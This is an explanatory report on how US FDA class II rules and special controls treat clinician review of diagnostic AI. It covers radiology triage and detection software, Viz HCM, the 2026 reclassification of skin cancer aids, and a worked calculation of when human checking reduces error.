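# Clinician Review as a Safeguard for Diagnostic AI under US Class II Device Rules

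## Device classes, special controls and the clinician's place in AI diagnosis

Diagnostic AI is software that analyses medical data, such as an X-ray or a heart tracing, and reports signs of disease. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates it as a medical device and places most of it in class II, the middle of three risk classes. Makers sell many of these products on the understanding that a doctor will review the output before anyone acts on it.

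Breast screening is a typical case. A radiologist opens a mammogram (X-ray images of the breasts) on which software has circled a small cluster of white specks. The radiologist should study the circled area, examine the rest of both breasts as carefully as if the software were not there, and then decide whether to call the patient back for more tests. The radiologist should dismiss the circle if it surrounds harmless calcium, and should find any tumour the software has missed elsewhere. This is called adjunctive use, in which the software's output informs a clinician's judgement but is never the sole basis for a decision. Nothing on the screen enforces this, so a radiologist with a long list still to read can glance at the circled area and move on without examining the rest.

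### Three classes and the test for class II

US law classifies medical devices by how much regulation they need to be acceptably safe. Every device must meet the general controls, which include reporting adverse events, registering manufacturing sites and maintaining a quality management system, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Class I consists of low-risk devices, for which the general controls are enough. High-risk devices belong in class III and need premarket approval, which requires the maker to produce clinical evidence about its own product.

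Section 513(a)(1)(B) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which FDA (2025) restated in a notice about radiology software, sets two conditions for Class II. General controls alone must be too weak to give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, and there must be enough information to write special controls that would give that assurance. Special controls are requirements for one type of device, such as performance testing, labelling or surveillance after sale, and they bind every maker of that type. The second condition is therefore met only if someone understands how a type of device fails well enough to write rules that contain the failures.

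Experts can disagree about whether that point has come. MelaFind images a skin lesion in several wavelengths of light, and Nevisense measures how the lesion resists an electric current. Both give extra information to a dermatologist who is considering a biopsy. FDA approved them as class III devices, in 2011 and 2017, and in July 2022 asked a panel of outside advisers about moving them to class II. Most panel members thought there was too little information to establish special controls, and wanted to know more about performance in real use. FDA went ahead, and the change took effect on April 24, 2026. FDA answered in *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Optical Diagnostic Devices for Melanoma* (2026) that it had sufficient information from MelaFind's approval file, published studies and its own public data. In response to the panel, it added controls, including a requirement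 for data on use after sale, which FDA can waive if the evidence before sale is strong enough. The new device type covers only adjunctive use by physicians with training in skin cancer.

### What counts as reasonable assurance

Section 860.7 of *21 CFR Part 860*, FDA's regulation on classifying devices, defines reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness without setting a numerical threshold. A device is reasonably safe when valid scientific evidence shows that its probable benefits to health outweigh its probable risks. It is reasonably effective when such evidence shows that its use will bring clinically significant results in a significant portion of the patients it is for. Both definitions apply to the device when used as intended, with adequate directions and warnings against unsafe use. The regulation also requires FDA to consider the intended users and the conditions under which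 they will work.

The clinician is part of the legal standard because FDA judges a product as used by its intended user, following the label. The same algorithm could therefore fail as a test for patients at home and pass as an aid for radiologists. The skin cancer panel thought accuracy thresholds should be higher for a standalone device than for one that a physician uses as an adjunct. On that view, the software is allowed to be wrong more often because a physician is there. FDA conceded in the same order that the accuracy of physicians using a device may change over time, or may differ from what premarket studies of old cases showed.

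Valid scientific evidence ranges from well-controlled investigations to well-documented case histories by qualified experts and significant human experience with a device already on sale. Isolated case reports and unsubstantiated opinions do not qualify. Proof of effectiveness should come mainly from well-controlled investigations, unless FDA decides that other evidence is sufficient. A well-controlled investigation needs a comparison, and for diagnostic software the obvious one is between aided and unaided reading, in which clinicians interpret cases with and without the device's output.

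By that standard, the belief that doctors catch software's mistakes is only an opinion until somebody tests it. But section 860.7 calls for evidence about the device in use and does not require a separate test of every assumption behind it. A manufacturer can show that radiologists do better on average with a product without showing what they do when the product is wrong.

A maker also does not have to prove that its device improves patients' health. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) linked FDA's authorisations up to December 2025 with trial registries and published papers. Only 34 of the devices had a registered prospective trial, which follows patients forward in time. Three had been evaluated on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. These figures make the evidence look somewhat weaker than it is, because makers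 also send FDA studies that they never register or publish, and some of the devices are scanners for which few people would expect a mortality trial. Even so, the evidence for diagnostic AI usually concerns accuracy, and the benefit to patients is mostly inferred from it.

### How a device reaches the market

Any device of a kind not on sale before May 28, 1976 automatically starts in class III, however low its risk. Diagnostic AI devices mostly leave that class by one of two routes.

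De Novo classification is for a device that has no predecessor. The maker asks FDA to put it in class I or II, either directly or after FDA has rejected a claim that it resembles an existing product. FDA then identifies the risks to health and looks for a way to reduce each one. If general and special controls can cover the risks, FDA issues an order that creates a new device type and sets its special controls. The Federal Register's *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging* (2026) records one such order, for Caption Health software that estimates the ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart pumps out with each beat. FDA received the request in September 2022 and granted it in February 2023. One risk FDA identified was that an inaccurate output would lead to worse diagnosis or treatment. To reduce that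 risk, FDA required testing of the algorithm and labelling that includes a description of the expertise a user needs.

Once FDA has created a device type in this way, later makers can take the easier route of 510(k) clearance. The maker names a predicate, a similar device already lawfully on sale, and FDA decides whether the new device is substantially equivalent to it. Both must have the same intended use. According to Laurent's summary of FDA's standard in *FDA AI-Enabled Medical Device Authorization Pathways* (2026), their technology must also be the same, or differ only in ways that raise no new questions of safety or effectiveness. The new device must also meet the special controls for its type. A 510(k) often needs no new clinical trials, but special controls can require clinical data, and the new ones for skin lesion devices do.

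Nearly all medical AI has come through the 510(k) route. FDA's public list, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, had 1,614 entries in September 2026. *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) counts 1,553 that came through 510(k), or 96 percent, 40 through De Novo classification and 21 through premarket approval. Radiology accounts for 1,230. Authorisations rose from an average of 1.8 a year between 1995 and 2014 to 264 a year between 2023 and 2025, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*.

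The total is a rough guide to the number of diagnostic products. FDA compiles the list mainly by searching public summaries for AI terms, and warns that it is not comprehensive. The list also includes MRI scanners, ultrasound machines and surgical robots, which may use AI to sharpen images or guide instruments rather than to diagnose disease.

The dominance of 510(k) matters for the clinician's role because a new product is subject to the special controls of its type and usually adopts the predicate's assumptions about who will check the output. FDA settles that question once, when it classifies the type, and dozens of later products can rely on the answer, even if their uses are quite different. For example, the official name of one radiology type refers to lesions suspicious of cancer, but under the same product code FDA also lists a program that scores strokes on brain scans and another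 for ultrasound of the fetal heart.

### Where the clinician stands

Most of the evidence on clinician review comes from radiology, where FDA has separate classification regulations for four types of computer-aided software. Computer-aided detection (CADe) marks places on an image that may be abnormal. Computer-aided diagnosis (CADx) characterises a finding, for example by estimating how likely it is to be malignant. CADe/x does both. Computer-aided triage (CADt) alerts staff to scans that look urgent or moves those scans up the reading queue. Autonomous devices, whose output people act on without a clinician first confirming it, fall outside these four types.

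These types correspond, loosely, to different positions for the clinician.

| What the clinician does | Usual device type | How an error gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the images alone, then sees the output and reconsiders | CADe (21 CFR 892.2070) | The clinician drops a correct first opinion, or takes an absence of marks as confirmation of a wrong one |
| Reads with the output already on screen | CADx (892.2060) and CADe/x (892.2090) | The output steers the clinician's attention from the start |
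| Confirms or rejects only what the device flags | CADe working as a first filter | Nobody looks at disease that the device did not flag |
| Reads every case, in an order the device has changed | CADt (892.2080) | An urgent case without an alert waits longer |
| Takes no part before someone acts on the result | Autonomous devices | Nobody checks the result, right or wrong |

The match is loose because how a clinician should use a product depends on its label, and makers can label a CADe product for reading with the marks already showing. Clinicians may also depart from the label. Reading the images without the marks first lets a clinician form an opinion that the software cannot have influenced, but it takes longer, so a busy department has a strong reason to turn the marks on at the start. A tired radiologist who looks only at the marked areas is just confirming the software's flags. The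 product is not authorised for that use, and no record will show that it happened.

A missed case has different consequences under triage. The radiologist still reads every scan, so a stroke that the software overlooks is in principle only diagnosed late, though that delay can mean permanent disability. A subtler danger is that a radiologist reads a scan less closely because the software raised no alert.

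Class II status does not in itself require clinician review. In April 2018 FDA put IDx-DR in class II, although it looks for diabetic retinopathy (damage to the retina from diabetes) without a physician reviewing the image. By contrast, according to the Congressional Research Service, Congress has excluded certain programs that make recommendations to health professionals from the legal definition of a device, provided, among other things, that the professional can independently review the basis for the recommendation. That exclusion does not cover software that analyses medical images, so FDA still regulates the radiology products.

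### Accuracy, and the errors left for the clinician

Three measures describe a diagnostic test's accuracy and what its results mean. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the test does not flag. Prevalence is the share of people tested who have the disease.

Suppose that 1,000 women have a screening mammogram and 10 of them have breast cancer, a prevalence of 1 percent. Suppose also that the software has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90 percent each. These round numbers do not describe any real product. The software marks 9 of the 10 women with cancer and 99 of the 990 without it.

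| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software marks the images | 9 | 99 | 108 |
| Software marks nothing | 1 | 891 | 892 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Only 9 of the 108 marked mammograms, about 8 percent, show a cancer. If the same software were used in a clinic where 20 percent of patients had cancer, 69 percent of its marks would be correct. Standalone performance, the accuracy of the algorithm's output with no clinician involved, is therefore a poor guide to how often a radiologist will find its marks correct unless the prevalence of cancer is also known.

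In the screening example, the software leaves the radiologist two different jobs. One is to dismiss 99 false marks, which is tedious, but each mark shows where to look again. The other is to find one cancer among 892 mammograms that the software left unmarked. The radiologist learns from experience that studying unmarked mammograms closely rarely turns up a cancer.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what a machine flags, or fails to flag, with too little checking. In the example, a radiologist might call back a healthy woman because the software circled something, or miss the tenth cancer because the software did not mark it. The opposite mistake is also possible, since a radiologist who has dismissed dozens of false marks may dismiss one of the nine correct ones.

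The evidence has to show whether the radiologist's review makes an inaccurate output safe enough, not just that a radiologist looks at every image. For these 1,000 women, that depends on how many of the 99 false marks the radiologist overrules, how many of the nine correct marks the radiologist accepts, and whether the radiologist finds the tenth cancer. It also depends on what the same radiologist would have found without the software.

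## What special controls require of diagnostic AI

Special controls let FDA require manufacturers to prove that clinicians can safely handle a product's errors. FDA pairs each risk identified for a device type with measures to reduce it, writes those measures into a regulation, and checks each new product of that type against the regulation before sale. Clinician review appears in most of these regulations, but usually as part of the device's description or its label. Only some of the regulations require evidence that clinicians do better with the software than without it.

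### From a list of risks to a regulation

Viz HCM went through all of these steps. The software analyses an electrocardiogram (ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity) for signs of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a disease that thickens the heart muscle. A clinician who receives an alert decides whether the patient needs follow-up, such as heart imaging. The maker, Viz.ai, requested De Novo classification in January 2023. FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Viz HCM* lists four risks for this type of device.

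| Risk to health | Measures against it |
|---|---|
| A false positive or false negative leads to wrong treatment or diagnosis | Clinical testing, non-clinical testing, labelling |
| The model is biased, or works less well in the patients it is meant for | Clinical testing, labelling |
| Someone uses it on the wrong patients or with unsupported equipment | Labelling, human factors assessment, software checks |
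| Clinicians rely too much on the output when deciding on follow-up | Human factors assessment, labelling |

The last row describes automation bias, although FDA does not use the term. The row lists two measures: human factors testing, which checks whether the intended users can use a device correctly from its interface and instructions, and labelling, which supplies those instructions.

FDA then turned the measures into special controls, but the wording changed. The table lists overreliance, but the human factors control requires the maker to evaluate the risk that users will misinterpret the output. A cardiologist who understands that an alert is only a suggestion can still overrely on it by ordering a scan without looking at the ECG. The labelling controls address overreliance more directly. The label must warn users not to rule out follow-up just because the software found nothing, and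 it must state that the output does not replace a full evaluation of the patient.

Viz.ai collected its human factors evidence by watching 16 cardiologists work through two scenarios. FDA reported that nobody made a use error, that 15 of the 16 acknowledged the alert, and that all of them showed they would not rely on the software to make a diagnosis. FDA thought testing only cardiologists was probably adequate, because other clinicians would be more inclined to refer a patient for follow-up, which is the software's purpose. But the group was small. If one user in six were prone to an error, a group of 16 would still show no errors about one time in twenty. Clinicians who know they are being tested also have good reason to be careful.

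Clinicians have many errors to catch with this product. In a test on 3,196 ECGs, the software detected 199 of 291 cases of the disease, a sensitivity of 68.4 percent, with a specificity of 99.1 percent. At that sensitivity, it would miss nearly a third of patients with the disease. Only about 2 people in 1,000 have the disease, and FDA estimated that at that prevalence 13.7 percent of alerts would be correct. A cardiologist would therefore see about six false alerts for every correct one.

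FDA accepted the false alerts because follow-up tests carry little risk and the disease is hard to find. It wrote that the specificity was high enough to address the risk of missed cases. That cannot be right as written, since specificity measures performance in people without the disease. A better defence is that the software runs alongside ordinary care, so a patient it misses is no worse off than before. But this holds only if clinicians do not take the absence of an alert as reassurance.

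Special controls apply from the date of the De Novo decision, but the regulation may be published years later. FDA's *CDRH New* (2026) lists the order for Viz HCM's device type under September 10, 2026. The Federal Register (2025) order for CADe/x software took effect in June 2025, but the classification had applied since May 2018. A recently dated regulation may therefore reflect a much older judgement about how clinicians will use the software.

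When a manufacturer submits a 510(k) for a later device of the same type, FDA reviews its data against the special controls for that type and checks that the label contains what the regulation requires. In April 2026, FDA refused to exempt several types of radiology software from this review, partly because performance varies between devices, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices through 510(k) in 2025, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*.

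The device type that began with Viz HCM has since expanded well beyond it. Innolitics' *21 CFR 870.2380* lists seven product codes under the regulation, for conditions that include coronary artery disease and high blood pressure in the lungs. One of them covers Apple's Hypertension Notification Feature, which FDA cleared in September 2025, according to RegDataLab's *SFR*. Its alerts go to the person wearing the Apple Watch, who may have no medical training, and a clinician becomes involved only if the wearer decides to see one.

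### How the requirements differ by device type

Under the regulation's definition, which Innolitics reproduces, CADt software does not remove any case from the reading queue, and the standard of care remains the default for every case. The maker must test whether the triage works, for example by measuring whether clinicians open urgent scans sooner. The label must summarise those results and the algorithm's diagnostic accuracy, according to FindLaw's *Radiological computer aided triage and notification software*.

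The regulation does not require the maker to test how carefully radiologists read scans that raised no alert, so it does not check the assumption that a missed alert causes only a delay.

CADe/x software affects the diagnosis more directly. Carey notes in *FDA issues final order reclassifying radiological CAD software* that FDA's definition covers fractures, lesions and other signs of disease. Under 21 CFR 892.2090, the software is not a replacement for a clinician's complete review or judgement. The regulation also requires stronger evidence than the triage regulation does. The maker must report the software's standalone performance and show that the intended readers detect or diagnose disease better with it. The label must describe the intended reading protocol, such as whether the radiologist looks at the images before seeing the software's marks.

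A test of aided reading captures some of the effects of automation bias. A product would fail if radiologists accepted so many of the software's errors that they performed worse overall with it than without it. But because the result is an average, a product can pass even if radiologists rarely correct it when it is wrong.

Quantitative imaging software, such as Caption Health's program for estimating the ejection fraction, produces a measurement. Under the Federal Register order of June 2026, the maker must test the software's accuracy with objective measures, such as a plot of the differences between its measurements and those of a reference method, or the overlap between outlines drawn by the software and by an expert. The test data must be independent of the training data and include enough cases from important groups of patients. The order does not require a test with clinicians. A cardiologist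 who doubts an ejection fraction can measure it again by hand, but the software is meant to save that work.

The table compares these types with the skin cancer aids that FDA moved to class II in 2026. The entries for heart-condition software follow the controls that FDA set when it classified Viz HCM.

| | CADt (892.2080) | CADe/x (892.2090) | Quantitative imaging with a PCCP (892.2055) | Heart-condition notification (870.2380) | Skin cancer aids (878.1820) |
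|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone testing | Yes, plus a test of triage | Yes | Yes | Yes, with data from at least three sites not used in training | Yes, with a 90 percent sensitivity target |
| Aided reading | No | Yes, must show improvement | No | No | Yes, must be superior to unaided |
| Human factors testing | No | No | No | Yes, on misinterpretation | Yes, on safe use |
| What the label covers about the user's role | Intended user and training | Intended reading protocol | Expertise needed | Output does not replace a full evaluation | Not for use as a standalone diagnostic |
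| Surveillance after sale | No | No | No, but the label must record changes | No | Yes, unless FDA finds it unnecessary |

A "no" means only that the regulation for that type does not contain the requirement. FDA can still ask for such evidence during review, and general controls such as reports of harm apply to all five types.

None of the five regulations lists clinician review as a special control. Instead, they mention clinicians in the device definition or the labelling requirements. These provisions bind the manufacturer. For example, CADt software marketed for removing normal scans from the queue would fall outside the device type and need a different authorisation. But the provisions do not bind a hospital's radiologists, who can read the scans as they choose.

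### Software that changes after clearance

A radiologist who uses the same software every day learns where it tends to go wrong. That experience can become misleading if the maker changes the algorithm. Ordinarily, a maker needs a new 510(k) for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) removes that step for changes that FDA has reviewed in advance. Congress added these plans to the law in December 2022.

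The quantitative imaging regulation includes predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) in its definition. The maker must document each planned change, explain how it will develop and validate the change, and assess the risks. Once the maker makes a change, the label must describe it and give the software's current performance. The label must also include a version history and explain how users will learn about changes.

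In the Federal Register order, FDA named two risks specific to these plans. A change could make the output inaccurate, or users could misuse the software because they misunderstand a change. FDA relies on the maker's documentation, risk management and label to address the second risk. The maker does not have to test whether clinicians notice or understand an update.

An update can change the clinician's job considerably. In the earlier example of 1,000 mammograms, a fall in specificity from 90 to 80 percent would double the number of false marks from 99 to 198. A maker might accept that to catch more cancers. Radiologists might then dismiss correct marks more quickly, along with the false ones.

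In its order on skin cancer aids, FDA gave expanding the training data and adjusting cut-off values as examples of changes that would probably need a new 510(k), unless a cleared PCCP covered them. It treated algorithms that keep learning while in use as a separate problem. MelaFind and Nevisense both have fixed algorithms, and FDA thought that an adaptive algorithm would very likely raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, which would rule out both devices as predicates.

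### The 2026 rules for skin cancer aids

The skin cancer order contains the most demanding controls of the five types. A maker must test the software alone and also test physicians with and without it. Both tests must reflect the intended patients and conditions of use, across factors such as age, site on the body and skin phototype (how the skin responds to sunlight).

In the standalone test, the software must reach a sensitivity of at least 90 percent for lesions with high metastatic potential (those likely to spread, such as melanoma), unless the maker justifies a lower figure on clinical grounds. One commenter wanted the lower end of the confidence interval to exceed 90 percent, but FDA did not write that into the regulation. Software that detects 93 of 100 melanomas has a measured sensitivity of 93 percent but would fail the commenter's test, because its 95 percent confidence interval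 runs from about 86 to 97 percent.

FDA set no minimum specificity and asked only for a clinical justification of the figure. A sensitivity target means little without attention to specificity, since a device that called every lesion suspicious would detect every melanoma. Another commenter proposed that sensitivity and specificity should add up to more than one, the minimum for doing better than chance.

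Software can also seem more accurate than it is if the benign lesions in the test are easy to recognise. Representative users, such as dermatologists, must therefore select the lesions, and the maker must justify the number and range of mimics, which are benign lesions that closely resemble cancer. The maker must also justify its ground truth, the reference diagnosis against which it judges the software. For many studies, FDA considers this to be the diagnosis by a specialist who examines the biopsied tissue under a microscope.

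The second test compares physicians with and without the device, and those who use it must characterise lesions with superior accuracy. FDA chose not to specify how makers should measure accuracy, and the measure they choose can affect the result. Suppose that dermatologists assess 100 suspicious lesions, of which 10 are melanomas. Without the device they correctly identify 9 melanomas and 45 of the 90 benign lesions. With it they correctly identify 8 melanomas and 60 benign lesions. Overall accuracy rises from 54% to 68%, mostly because they recognise more benign lesions and so spare patients biopsies, but they miss one more melanoma. The text of the regulation does not rule out such a study, though FDA could reject it when reviewing the maker's choice of measure.

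The label must state that the device is not intended for use as a standalone diagnostic or to confirm a clinical diagnosis. It must also state that the device is for physicians trained in diagnosing and managing skin cancer, and describe any training they need before using it. It must summarise both kinds of test, including results for relevant groups of patients, and identify groups for whom the device may work less well. It must explain how to interpret each output and what could go wrong if a user misinterprets it.

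Unless it waives surveillance after sale, FDA generally expects makers to keep to this timetable.

| Step | Expected timing |
|---|---|
| Maker submits a complete study protocol | Within 30 days of the clearance letter |
| FDA approves the protocol | Within 90 days of the clearance letter |
| First patient enrols | Within 6 months of protocol approval |
| 20 percent of patients have enrolled | Within 12 months of protocol approval |
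| 50 percent of patients have enrolled | Within 24 months of protocol approval |
| All patients have enrolled | Within 36 months of protocol approval |
| Maker submits the final report | 3 months after the last patient's last follow-up |

The maker should also report progress every year, and report on enrolment every six months if it misses a target. FDA expects makers to meet these dates, but the regulation requires only that the protocol include rules on starting, enrolling and reporting. A maker that used all the time available would submit its final report about three and a half years after clearance, or later if patients needed a long follow-up. Physicians could use the device throughout that period.

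The regulation also lets a maker combine data from before and after sale to meet the testing requirements, which include proof that physicians do better with the device. In principle, part of that proof could arrive after the device is in use, although FDA would still have to be satisfied with the premarket data before clearing it.

### The advisory panel's objections

The outside advisers who met in July 2022 agreed with FDA that general controls were not enough, but most thought it was too early to write special controls. Several thought the devices should stay in class III. The advisers also disagreed about how dangerous the devices were. Some thought a false negative could carry a high risk even though the physician was supposed to treat the output as only one piece of information.

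FDA responded by pointing to the evidence it already had, which included Nevisense's main trial. It also wrote that it does not need data from real use before establishing special controls. The law allows it to set special controls for a new device type based on a single device, as in De Novo classification, so FDA reasoned that two devices could be enough.

The legal point is sound, but it does not resolve the panel's scientific concern. Two approved devices may satisfy the statute but provide little evidence of how dermatologists behave after years of use. FDA's databases of recalls and reports of harm also provide weak evidence on this, because someone has to recognise an error before reporting it. A dermatologist who accepts a false negative may never learn that the lesion was a melanoma, and may not connect the device with an advanced cancer the patient develops later.

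Panel members wanted FDA to add several risks to its list, including worse performance in some groups of patients, poor user training, distress from wrong results, and drift in an algorithm's performance over time. FDA agreed with many of these concerns but placed them under risks already on the list, mainly false results and use error. It also strengthened the controls in response, adding requirements to test patients across risk factors and to describe in the label the patients whose data trained the algorithm.

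FDA's answer on drift is more important for clinician review. It treated algorithm drift as a small problem because the two existing devices do not change in use. FDA conceded that physicians can change, and it classed shifts in their accuracy as a risk of false results due to use error or improper use. That category is an awkward fit, because a dermatologist who has seen a device give hundreds of correct answers may gradually examine lesions less closely without breaking any instruction on the label. FDA added the surveillance requirement partly to address this risk, which makes its power to waive surveillance more significant.

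More than 50 commenters also responded to the proposal or the panel meeting, most of them individual medical professionals. Supporters thought class II would give patients better access to the devices, and one said they knew of no meaningful harm from several years of wide use in Europe. Some opponents argued that no uniform set of tests could suit every device. FDA agreed that a single study design would be wrong and replied that the controls allow studies tailored to each product.

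Others feared that untrained people would use the devices. FDA answered that the devices are for prescription use by physicians with the right training and that the label must say so. It similarly told supporters who wanted to use the devices for general screening or triage that those uses would need additional data. These answers clearly define the authorised use but offer less protection against a clinic that ignores it.

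### The adjunctive-use argument

FDA relied on the physician's role at several points in the order. When it rejected the panel's request for more data, it noted that adjunctive use presents less risk than standalone use would. It also cited the physician's role to support its view that the special controls could contain the consequences of a wrong output, and to explain why makers of these devices need not report minor changes the way class III makers do. So the assumption that physicians will exercise their own judgement supports both the move to class II and some of the lighter duties that come with it.

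The same order lists overreliance as a risk to health. FDA described it as a form of use error, in which the physician fails to follow the proper protocol. FDA's example is a physician who decides how to manage a patient based only on the device's output, which may lower accuracy.

FDA can consistently hold that the device is safer when physicians use it as an adjunct and recognise that some of them will not use it that way. But the argument then depends on how well the controls keep physicians to adjunct use. FDA's table lists precision testing, human factors testing and labelling as the measures for use error as a whole.

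Precision testing examines whether the device gives consistent results across operators and in difficult conditions. This helps guard against some use errors, such as a badly taken reading, but not against overreliance. A device can be consistently wrong about the same kind of lesion, and its consistency may make a physician trust it more.

Human factors testing is more relevant. In explaining the controls, FDA wrote that the assessment must show that users can use the device correctly according to its intended use, and it linked this to the risk that they will not follow the instructions. The regulation requires evidence that intended users can use the device safely. A maker could meet this requirement with a short session showing that dermatologists understand the output. Such a session would reveal a confusing display but would be unlikely to reveal a habit that takes months to form.

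The label tells physicians not to use the device as a standalone diagnostic. This makes the intended use clear and may matter in a dispute over who was responsible for an error. Experiments could show whether such statements change what clinicians do, but FDA cited none in the order.

The strongest protection against overreliance is the requirement that physicians perform better with the device than without it, which FDA's table lists under false results. Unlike the three measures for use error, this requirement tests the combined result of the software's errors and the physicians' responses to them. It supports the adjunctive-use argument, at least for the physicians and lesions in the study. It cannot show how often the physicians corrected the device, because the regulation does not require makers to report results separately for the cases in which the device was wrong. Makers will usually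 already have the data to do this if they record each physician's answer with and without the output.

Those cases matter because the physician uses the device after already finding a lesion suspicious and considering a biopsy. FDA treated this as a reason for lower risk, and in one way it is, since the device is not screening for disease that nobody has noticed. But if the device wrongly suggests that a melanoma is benign, it can lead the physician to skip a biopsy that they might well have taken without it, and so miss the cancer. The physician protects the patient from that error only by sometimes taking a biopsy despite a benign result.

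Surveillance after sale could show how often physicians miss melanomas because they trust the device, but only if the protocol covers patients who had no biopsy. When a physician accepts a reassuring output and takes no biopsy, there is no tissue to examine, so a study that counted only biopsied lesions would leave out these missed melanomas. To find them, the maker would have to follow unbiopsied patients long enough to see whether a cancer appeared. The regulation does not specify whether makers must do this, so it depends on the protocol that FDA approves for each device.

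## A calculation of when a human check reduces error

The rules for skin cancer aids do not require makers to report how often physicians correct a wrong output or overturn a right one. Those two rates and the device's error rate determine whether a human check reduces error. A short calculation shows that review can make an accurate device's results worse.

### The break-even point

Let e be the share of cases in which the device is wrong. Let c be the correction rate, the share of those wrong outputs that the clinician puts right, and let h be the harmful override rate, the share of correct outputs that the clinician wrongly overturns. The clinician leaves e(1 − c) of all cases uncorrected and spoils another (1 − e)h, so:

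error after review = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)h

Review helps only if this is smaller than e, which simplifies to:

ec > (1 − e)h

The left side is the errors that the clinician removes, and the right side is the errors that the clinician adds.

Suppose a device is wrong in 5 percent of cases and the clinician wrongly overturns 2 percent of its correct outputs. In 1,000 cases the device makes 50 errors and the clinician adds 19, so review reduces the error rate only if the clinician corrects more than 19 of the 50, or 38 percent. If the clinician corrects 30 percent of the device's errors, the overall error rate rises to 5.4 percent; at 60 percent, it falls to 3.9 percent.

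If the device is wrong in 1 percent of cases and the clinician performs as before, the device makes 10 errors in 1,000 cases and the clinician adds about 20. Even if the clinician corrected all 10 device errors, about 20 errors would remain, twice as many as the device makes alone. The table gives the correction rate above which review reduces errors.

| Device error rate | h = 0.5% | h = 1% | h = 2% |
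|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.5% | 9% | 18% |
| 5% | 9.5% | 19% | 38% |
| 2% | 24.5% | 49% | 98% |
| 1% | 49.5% | 99% | Impossible |

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, use the same formula without h for people who check AI-generated labels, so checking can never do harm in their model. But Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that human oversight can introduce errors.

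Skilled clinicians can fail the test too. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) gives an invented example of 1,000 cases in which a clinician working alone is wrong in 95, a language model is wrong in 75, and both are wrong in 15. If the clinician reviewed the model's answers by always substituting their own, they would correct 60 of its 75 errors, a correction rate of 80 percent. But they would also overturn 80 correct answers and finish with 95 errors instead of 75, so to improve on the model they would have to recognize when to keep its answer.

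This calculation compares the reviewed device with the device alone. The aided-reading tests that FDA requires for some device types instead compare the aided clinician with the unaided clinician. In the example, a clinician and model with a joint error rate of 8.5 percent would make fewer errors than the unaided clinician but more than the model alone.

### Missed disease and false alarms

A single error rate counts a missed cancer and a needless recall as equally bad. It also hides that c and h mean different things for patients with and without the disease. In patients with the disease, a correction means finding something the device did not flag, and a harmful override means dismissing a true flag. In patients without it, a correction means dismissing a false flag, and a harmful override means raising suspicion about someone the device had rightly cleared. The formula works for both groups,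 with separate values of c and h for each.

A clinician who checks only flagged cases cannot catch a cancer the device missed, so c is zero among people with the disease. If the device has a sensitivity of 90 percent and the clinician upholds 95 percent of its true flags, sensitivity after review is 0.90 × 0.95, or 85.5 percent. This kind of review can reduce false alarms, but it increases the number of missed cancers whenever the clinician rejects a true flag.

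A screening programme with 10,000 examinations might include 60 cancers. In *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system*, Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2025) reported a similar rate in Norway, where radiologists found 5.9 cancers per 1,000 examinations. Software with 90 percent sensitivity and specificity would flag 54 of the 60 cancers and 994 healthy women. It would clear the other 8,952 examinations, including 6 with cancer.

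Suppose the reader upholds 95 percent of the true flags and dismisses 90 percent of the false ones. Suppose also that a reader who also examines the cleared mammograms finds 3 of the 6 cancers there and recalls 1 percent of the healthy women. These rates are invented to show the arithmetic.

| | Missed cancers | Healthy women recalled | Total error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 6 | 994 | 10.0% |
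| Reader checks flagged cases only | 8.7 | 99 | 1.1% |
| Reader checks every case | 5.7 | 189 | 1.9% |
| Nobody is recalled | 60 | 0 | 0.6% |

Missed cancers are a more sensible basis for ranking the options than total errors. By total errors, checking only the flagged cases is better than checking everything, and abolishing the screening programme is better than either. Checking only the flagged cases removes nearly 90 percent of all errors but misses more cancers than the software does alone, because the reader dismisses some true flags. To make up for those dismissals, the reader has to find more than 2.7 of the 6 cancers among the cleared mammograms, a correction rate of more than 45 percent.

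### Searching for one cancer in 1,500

Those six cancers are hard to find because they are rare, about one in every 1,500 cleared examinations. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (2016) puts the North American rate at three or four cancers per 1,000 women screened. At that rate, the United States would have only about one cancer in every 2,600 cleared examinations.

Psychologists have studied long watches for rare signals since the Second World War, when radar operators began to miss aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes on shift. Norman Mackworth reproduced the effect by asking Royal Air Force observers to watch a clock hand for two hours and report when it jumped two positions instead of one. Their performance dropped after half an hour, a decline researchers call a vigilance decrement.

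The effect may not carry over to mammography. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, analysed readings by 360 experts in England, covering more than a million women. As the experts read up to 200 women's mammograms without a break of 20 minutes or more, their sensitivity did not fall, they read faster, and they recalled fewer healthy women. One likely reason sensitivity held up is that a mammogram, unlike a radar blip, stays on the screen until the reader has finished. But screening found cancer in about one in 120 of these women, so the study does not show how well experts would read a set of mammograms in which cancer was twelve times rarer.

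People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, a separate problem called the low-prevalence effect. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested this on breast radiologists at a US hospital. Over nine months they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload, which kept cancers at about 1 percent of cases. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half had cancer, and missed 12 percent of the cancers. All six found 7 of the 15 cancers that the practice had missed.

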